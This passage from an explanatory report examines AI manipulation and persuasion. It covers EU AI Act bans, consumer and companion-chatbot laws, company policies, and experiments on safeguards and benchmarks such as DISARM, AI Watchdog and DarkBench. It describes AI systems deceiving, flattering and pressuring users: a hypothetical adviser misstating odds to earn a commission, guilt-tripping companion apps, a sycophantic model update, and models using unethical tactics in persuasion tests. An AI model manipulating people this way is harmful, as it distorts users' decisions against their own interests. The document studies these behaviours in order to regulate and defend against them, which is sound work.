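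Covert influence needs a different test, because the people running it won't cooperate. Platforms could regularly search a random sample of discussions for AI accounts, instead of waiting for complaints, and publish how many they find and how users respond to them. Finding many previously undetected accounts that change minds as often as the Zurich ones did would be strong evidence that observers have been missing real influence. If thorough searches kept finding few such accounts, or many that people ignored, the sceptics' explanation would be much more convincing.

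## What do laws and company policies forbid?

Few rules forbid AI persuasion itself. The European Union bans manipulative AI only where it is likely to do significant harm. Consumer law in Europe and the United States can apply to smaller harms but covers only commerce. AI companies forbid manipulation more broadly in the rules they write for their models, but they mostly judge for themselves whether the models comply.

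### The EU ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU. Article 5 lists the practices it bans outright. The first two bans, on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, have applied since February 2025. Amendments passed in 2026 did not roll back anything already in force, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company that breaks any of these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company, the limit is the lower of the two.

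Article 5(1)(a) bans a manipulative system only if all of the following are true:

- Someone places the system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
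- That decision causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission reads each condition. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

Subliminal techniques work without people noticing them, such as flashing an image too quickly to see. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Commission's example is a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses.

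The ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission applies it to systems that picked up manipulative techniques from their training data or learned to use them to win approval from human raters. An adviser that learned to frighten Maria because fear earned commissions could break the law. The ban also covers pressure that people notice but can't resist, so the guilt-tripper's obvious aim doesn't exempt it. But the Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions, and it treats most hallucinations similarly.

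The Commission considers that a person needs to know the options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI might be affecting her behaviour to make an informed decision. It borrows its test for distortion from consumer law. A regulator has to prove only that the technique was likely to change the mind of an average member of the group it targeted, not that it actually changed a particular person's mind. If the system tailored its messages to one person, the regulator can consider the likely effect on that person instead.

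The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission judges whether it is significant by its severity, how it accumulates, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. A wellbeing chatbot that pushed some users into dangerous exercise would break the law even if its provider had meant to help them. A chatbot that used subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking would not break it, because their discomfort is temporary and the benefit to their health outweighs it. The Act does not ban process harm alone, although anyone who thinks that manipulation always does process harm would say that the second chatbot wrongs its users.

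### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it applies whatever technique the system uses, and even if the person can still make an informed decision. The European Commission reasons that people in these groups are already less able to protect themselves. Its examples include a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture, and an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans.

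Heavy debt and temporary unemployment can count as a specific economic situation, but loneliness does not, because anyone may feel lonely. A companion app that exploited loneliness would therefore be forbidden only if it met the conditions of the first ban. The same is true of an adviser that exploited Maria's fear of missing out. The second ban could apply if she were deep in debt and the adviser targeted her for that reason.

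### Applying the test to Maria's adviser

Suppose the investment company offers its adviser in the EU, and the adviser tells Maria that the risky fund has a 40% chance of a gain when the company's data show 30%.

| Condition | The case against the company | How contested it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Use of an AI system | The company provides the adviser to its customers | Hardly at all |
| Technique | The adviser gives a false forecast that favours the fund | Little if the system prompt asked for it, more if the company blames a hallucination |
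| Distorted decision | At the true odds, Maria would have chosen the steady fund | Somewhat, since she might have taken the risk anyway |
| Significant harm | She gives up £30 of expected gain, and ends up £150 worse off if the risky fund loses | Strongly |

The argument would mostly be about whether the harm was significant. If Maria had invested 200 times as much, she would face a 70% chance of losing £20,000, which most people would call significant. With the original sums, a regulator would have to rely on the number of customers affected. If 100,000 people switched funds for the same reason, they would give up a total of £3 million in expected gain.

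The European Commission's guidelines support both sides. The Commission considers the number of people affected relevant to significance, but it also requires that the effects on individuals be "material and significant in each case". Read strictly, this requirement means that £3 million isn't enough if each customer loses only a small sum.

The one-sided adviser would also have a limited defence on technique. Everything it says is true, and the Commission accepts that advertising is not manipulative in itself. But the Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. The Commission also expects lawful persuasion to include an explanation of the system's objectives, which an adviser that hides its sales commission does not give.

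Another part of the Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. That would help Maria little, because she already knows the adviser is an AI. She doesn't know who it is working for.

### Enforcement and the code of practice

National authorities enforce Article 5, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. However, since 27 July 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had sole responsibility for systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. That would cover ChatGPT, but not an AI adviser that an investment company built on another company's model.

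The Commission also gained powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate the models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Its first step was to send more than 30 AI companies requests for information about safety, security and copyright on 1 September, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. These requests were not findings that any company had broken the law, and they concerned the duties of model developers, not the ban on manipulative systems.

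Developers can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet those duties. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess, along with loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It roughly defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers. The developer defines levels of risk in advance, tests the model, and decides whether the risk is acceptable with the existing safeguards. The developer therefore has wide discretion, although the Commission can now question its reasoning.

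The code covers beliefs as well as behaviour, which matters for elections. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) objected in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that a draft of Article 5 protected people's behaviour but not their preferences, so an AI could change what people want now and affect what they do much later. The Commission's guidelines partly address this objection by covering effects on how people form opinions and beliefs. But the ban still requires a decision that leads to significant harm, and it is hard to say what harm a voter suffers by voting for a different candidate.

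### Consumer protection law

Maria's case is easier under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision. The European Commission points out that the directive doesn't require significant harm. Hiding a commission from someone who thinks she is getting impartial advice could break it even if she lost only £30.

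On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the directive. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would keep the directive's substance but apply directly in every member state. It would also add nearly twenty more specific obligations, covering manipulative design, addictive features and AI agents that act on people's behalf. The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, see significant advances in the proposal but leave open whether it would protect consumers well where AI agents are involved.

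In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. Misleading omissions count, so the one-sided adviser's silence about its commission could be deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

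Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury. So the £3 million that Maria and the other customers gave up would make a stronger case under this rule than under the strict reading of the AI Act.

### Rules for companion chatbots

Some American states have laws specifically for companion chatbots. New York's, in effect since November 2025, requires companies to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human, and to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. California's law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and is similar, but it requires the notice only if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If the company knows that a user is a child, it must also suggest a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation of California's law can sue for at least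 $1,000 per violation.

These laws focus on disclosure and emergencies, not on manipulation. An earlier version of the California bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards that keep people using a chatbot, but legislators removed that requirement. Neither law has a general ban on replies like those companion apps gave to users trying to say goodbye. Disclosure is also a weak defence against influence, since people in several experiments changed their views even though they knew they were talking to an AI. Krook (2025) makes the same criticism of the EU's disclosure rules in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, and cites evidence that disclosure labels can increase people's trust in a system.

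China's rules address dependence more directly. Since 2022 they have banned recommendation algorithms that induce addiction or excessive spending. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures for AI services that imitate human personalities and engage users emotionally. The draft prohibited emotional manipulation and the use of misleading information to push users into unreasonable decisions. It also barred providers from designing services to replace human contact or make people dependent. A service would have to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and a human would have to take over any conversation in which a user said they intended to kill themselves.

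The Chinese draft thus regulated more of a product's design than the two American laws did, but its terms were vaguer. A company can easily tell whether it has displayed a notice, but would find it much harder to tell whether a friendly chatbot is meant to replace human contact.

### What AI companies forbid

Some company policies require extra precautions before the release of a model that reaches a specified level of dangerous capability. Others set rules for how the model should behave in each conversation.

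| Policy | What it restricts | What would trigger action | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Releasing a model with dangerous manipulative ability and too few safeguards | Evidence that the model has reached the critical level | How much influence is systematic and what harm is severe |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Nothing on persuasion since April 2025 | No persuasion result | Whether other policies are enough |
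| OpenAI's Model Spec | Steering users towards an agenda of the model's own | A reply that breaks the rule | When emphasis becomes selective |
| Anthropic's constitution | Influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or biases | A request or reply that breaks the rule | Which emotional appeals are accurate and relevant |

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's threshold as "exploratory". The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations, in ways that could lead to severe harm. DeepMind's experiments can measure only small, safe outcomes, so the company has to estimate from them whether a model could do something much worse. King writes that the company is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes situations.

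OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks. The company removed persuasion in April 2025 because it did not fit new criteria that limit the framework to severe harm, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

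The decision is partly defensible because harm from persuasion usually builds up over many conversations, and a company can often respond after release by changing the model or banning an account. But investigating misuse cannot replace measuring capability. Investigators will not detect every operation, and a regular test would show when a new model had become much more persuasive than the last. OpenAI is still committed to assessing harmful manipulation because it signed the EU code.

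The Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution set no minimum level of harm, so they can forbid a lie that costs Maria £30. The Model Spec counts concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering. It allows persuasive political writing for a general audience but not political manipulation that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group. The constitution permits Claude to change people's minds with evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. Under its test for manipulation, something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. A deployer may restrict what Claude talks about but may not use it to manipulate users against their own interests with tactics such as false urgency or threats.

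A written rule works only as well as the model has been trained to follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited flattering users when the company released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always tried to promote a conspiracy theory when Costello and colleagues told it to.

### Should small harms to many people count?

The main criticism of a high threshold is that it misses small harms to many people, even when they add up to a large total. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports the Commission's estimate that its Digital Fairness proposals could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That is roughly €30 for each of the EU's about 450 million people, which hardly anyone would call a significant loss.

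Krook also notes that a chatbot could worsen someone's mental health over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. The AI Act covers harm that accumulates. But an investigator would have to show that the conversations caused the decline, which would be hard when no single one looks harmful and much else in the person's life may have changed.

Defenders of a high threshold reply that a low one would cover ordinary advertising. A countdown on a sale exploits people's fear of missing out and probably leads some to buy things they don't need. If that were enough for a fine of 7% of turnover, companies would avoid much harmless marketing, and regulators would have far more cases than they could handle. The Commission cites the high fines as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly.

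This reply is a strong argument against abolishing the threshold, but a weaker one against adding up the harm across people. The law could count the £3 million lost by all the adviser's customers and still require proof of a manipulative or deceptive technique, so an honest advertisement would remain legal however many people saw it. The countdown would be a harder case because its total effect could also be large, and regulators would need a much clearer account of which techniques are manipulative.

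Current EU law avoids some of this difficulty by reserving its highest fines for significant harm and leaving smaller commercial harms to consumer law. That works fairly well for Maria because she is a customer. It does much less for a voter misled by a campaign's chatbot, because the voter buys nothing and may not be significantly harmed individually, even if the chatbot misleads enough people to change the election result.

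## Which safeguards work?

Some safeguards have changed what people believed or chose in an experiment, but others have only changed what a model writes, which may not protect anyone. In Google DeepMind's study, for example, extra manipulative cues rarely made Gemini more persuasive. A filter that removed those cues would prevent some process harm but might not change people's decisions.

### Saying what the AI is, or what it is for

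The EU's disclosure rule for AI systems took effect on 2 August 2026, but labels that identify an AI have done little to reduce persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message from GPT-4o supporting one of four little-discussed policies. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Support rose by 9.7 points on average. The difference between readers who saw the AI label and those who saw no label was 0.1 points, give or take about two points, although nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

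Some studies covered in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) found that people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI. But people can rate a message as less persuasive and still change their minds because of it.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels in conversations between 1,500 British adults and the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. It moved people by only 6.3 points in a third group, which also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

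The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

A much vaguer warning can also work. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in political views by 48%, or about two points on a 100-point scale. Also telling participants which side the AI would take made no clear difference.

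Warnings may protect shoppers less. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 55.5% of participants chose a product the chatbot was promoting even after a briefing and a "Sponsored" label, compared with about 61% without them. Someone choosing between unfamiliar products may have little information besides the chatbot's description, even if they distrust it.

Disclosing intent therefore weakens persuasion but doesn't prevent it. Disclosure also depends on the deployer telling the truth. Maria's investment company could disclose the commission, but a company that wanted to hide it could lie, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. A goal that the AI acquired in training would be even harder to disclose.

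### Exposing tactics as they happen

The largest reduction in these experiments came from an interface called DISARM, which Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, published in October 2026. They asked 488 Americans to seek advice from an AI that was secretly pursuing a harmful goal, such as steering them towards risky investments. Participants sent seven to ten messages. About half used an ordinary chat window, while the others used DISARM, which worked as follows:

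1. After the AI's third reply, a notice warned the user that the chatbot could be manipulative.
2. Tags marked the replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure.
3. If the user opened a reply, the interface highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and explained the hidden goal it might serve.
4. A summary, laid out like a nutrition label, counted the tactics so far.

Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a difference of about 12 points (uncertainty range roughly 8 to 16). Smith and colleagues report this as a 78% reduction, but the percentage is less certain than the difference in points. This is because the researchers offered participants topics they had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people are asked again, even if nothing has happened in between.

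DISARM also had an advantage that no real product would have, because its tags came from the manipulative AI's own plan, which stated the tactic and goal before each reply. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, a language model agreed with two human annotators barely more often than chance, and the annotators agreed only moderately with each other. This differs from the problem with detectors that fail to track belief change, because the model here could not reliably recognise the tactics.

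Every conversation in the study was manipulative, so the study doesn't show whether people would also reject good advice that the interface flagged by mistake. It tested all the parts of DISARM together in a single session, and users may start to ignore the tags once they get used to them.

### Alerts and training

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested alerts that didn't depend on the chatbot's cooperation. A separate model read each reply and, when it detected one of five manipulative patterns, made a cartoon dog bark and ask the user to think again. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used these patterns at fixed points.

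| Protection | Share of the chatbot's manipulative suggestions that people followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A briefing on the patterns beforehand | 60.0% |
| A briefing and an exercise in writing one | 59.3% |
| An alert that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| An alert that users had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable alert had a statistically clear effect. With 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a benefit of about 12 points from the briefings, and it doesn't show that requiring a reply makes an alert less effective. When the chatbot recommended a hotel that was more expensive and had lower ratings than its neighbour, half of the participants with no safeguard chose it, compared with 13% of those who got dismissable alerts.

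The alerts worked even though the dog barked at about four of the 18 ordinary replies in each person's conversations. They did not make people better at identifying manipulation, and 80% of participants across the whole study never used the button for reporting it. A safeguard can evidently change choices without improving recognition, and the reverse is also possible. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a campaign that showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users and made viewers better at spotting those techniques. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five other studies in which such training helped people recognise emotional manipulation without helping them tell true from false, unless they were also reminded to consider accuracy.

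Teaching people how language models work has shown some effect on whether an AI can persuade them. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people play the part of a model going through pre-training and post-training, while a control group watched a video on the history of AI. The 274 participants then met an AI that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money from them for no stated cause, or recommended hotels. Training lowered the AI's odds of success by 42%. For example, if the AI persuaded half of the untrained people, it would persuade about 37% of the trained ones. The uncertainty range for this reduction is 4% to 65%, so the benefit could be very small.

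Ideally, training would make people better at telling legitimate requests from scams, not just more suspicious of both. Among participants who agreed to pay, those with training gave more to the charity than those without ($72 versus $63) and less to the scammer ($43 versus $61). This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the comparison excludes everyone who refused and the groups were small.

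### Time to think

Many laws make people wait before a risky purchase or let them cancel afterwards. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) cites waiting periods for guns in some American states and cooling-off periods for large contracts. The nearest evidence on AI concerns mistaken suggestions, not persuasion. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), people disagreed with an AI's wrong predictions about 15 percentage points more often when given 25 seconds to decide instead of 10. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested a 30-second wait before people saw the AI's suggestion, so that they would form their own view first.

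A cooling-off period should help most against tactics that depend on a quick decision, such as false urgency. If Maria's adviser had stirred up her fear of missing out, the fear might pass overnight. If it had falsely told her that the risky fund has a 40% chance of a gain, she would still believe that the next morning. Waiting would then help only if she used the time to ask someone else. Persuasive effects fade over months, but few purchases can wait that long.

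### A second AI

Another AI could argue the other side to Maria. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was the correct one about half the time. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after sessions with a single copy.

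The single adviser's average combines two strong effects that cancelled out. When the adviser argued against a wrong answer, 75% of final answers were right, but when it argued against a right answer, only 49% were. An adviser that people knew to be honest would therefore help them more than the single adviser did on average. Debate is most useful to someone who, like Maria, can't tell whether her adviser is honest.

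*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gain when Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar scientific topics. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, though more than four in ten answers were still wrong. With a single adviser, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Using another AI as the judge was unreliable. Debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate, but it seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate.

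The second AI also has to be independent. Sasaki (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, added an AI that played a fellow listener. People changed their attitudes less when it remained unconvinced and more when it gave in. A company could therefore supply its own "second opinion" and have it doubt the risky fund at first and then endorse it.

### Tests of what models write

Benchmarks measure propensity, so they can tell a developer which model to fix but not how many people it would harm. *DarkBench* is the best-known benchmark for manipulative design. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, gave 14 models 660 prompts written to provoke six kinds of behaviour:

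- favouring the developer's own products
- building a false friendship to keep the user
- flattering the user's opinions
- posing as a being with feelings
- producing harmful content
- changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o judged the replies and found the behaviour in 48% of them. Rates ranged from 13% for flattery to 79% for changing a text's meaning. The prompts were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so 48% is not an estimate for ordinary use. Each test covered a single reply, so it would miss tactics that develop over a conversation. The judges may also be biased, since Gemini was more lenient than the others about Gemini models favouring Google's products.

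*PersuSafety* tests whole conversations. In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 472 unethical persuasion tasks, such as financial scams, and 100 neutral ones. GPT-4o played the person being persuaded, in conversations of up to 15 turns. The researchers counted refusals by hand, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the remaining conversations for 15 unethical tactics. Human checkers found 92.6% of its scores accurate.

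Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also one of the models tested, refused the most tasks but used unethical tactics heavily in those it accepted. It may still be less dangerous overall than a model that refuses less often. For example, a hypothetical model that accepts 10% of harmful tasks and manipulates in 90% of those does so in 9% of all tasks, while one that accepts 80% and manipulates in half of those does so in 40%. Claude's result does show that a refusal rate can't replace a test of how a model behaves after it accepts a task. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) explains that another measure, the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, records only whether a model tries to persuade.

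### Why a simulated person is a poor substitute

Researchers can test scams without hurting anyone by having AI models play the targets, but the models don't respond as people do. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models' judgments of which arguments were persuasive agreed only slightly with people's (0.08 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility, so a test with a simulated target could make a guilt trip look safer than it is. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that simulated people changed their beliefs more often than real people, but by less each time.

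These differences are not surprising, because a simulated customer has no savings to lose and doesn't get tired or embarrassed. It can also take in 37 claims as easily as three, so it may not be overwhelmed as a human reader would be. Liu and colleagues left charitable requests out of their benchmark because the simulated targets accepted them too readily. The professional canvassers' small effect on donations suggests that real people are much less willing to give.

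The evidence for safety training and path-specific objectives is limited because the main tests of both used simulated users instead of people. Even a test on people can measure the wrong thing. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, the AI versions that people felt they had learned most from did not win more signatures. A safeguard that makes people sceptical of the facts an AI presents might therefore protect their opinions without stopping the AI from getting them to act.

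### Keeping useful persuasion

The simplest safeguard would be a model that refuses to persuade anyone of anything, but it could not talk someone out of a conspiracy theory, encourage a frightened patient to accept treatment, or help a student prepare one side of a debate. Warnings have a milder form of the same drawback. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing intent made people think worse of the campaign and favour harsher penalties for it, and a public health agency that was open about its aims might face the same reaction. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in AI generally from their warning, but they did not test whether it also weakens persuasion that helps people.

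Developers have at least three alternatives to refusal.

| Rule | What Maria's adviser would do | Main weakness | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to persuade | Decline to recommend a fund | Loses helpful persuasion too | AI can correct false beliefs, which this rule would prevent |
| Require accuracy | Give the true 30% chance of a gain | Allows selective facts | Weakened the case for conspiracy theories much more than the case against |
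| Present both sides | Make the best case for each fund | Can make a weak case look equal to a strong one | Debates raised accuracy by 7 and 16 points |
| Act only on the user's stated aims | Compare £50 with £20, because Maria wants the highest expected gain | The aims may be harmful or mistaken | Not tested in these experiments |

Accuracy and balance partly make up for each other's weaknesses. An adviser that must mention the strongest facts against its own recommendation can't mislead Maria simply by leaving out the steady fund's advantages. But balance should reflect the strength of the evidence. Giving equal time to the claim that vaccines contain microchips would mislead people about how much support it has.

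Acting on the user's aims deals most directly with a hidden goal, because the commission on the risky fund is not one of Maria's aims. It also allows one-sided persuasion when the user wants it, such as the best case against their own opinion. However, a user's stated aim may be to stop taking a medicine they need, and a model that never questioned aims would be as sycophantic as one trained on approval. A model should be free to object openly and give its reasons, as long as it leaves the decision to the user. If a user asks for messages to persuade other people, those people's aims matter too, but they are not in the conversation to state them.

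The most promising policy for an adviser is to follow the last three rules and refuse only requests to deceive or pressure someone. A trial could randomly assign people to an adviser that follows this policy, one that refuses to persuade, or one with no such rules. It would measure how many people with a false belief correct it and how many people offered a bad product turn it down. Measuring only resistance to the product would favour the adviser that refuses to persuade, even if it left many people with false beliefs.
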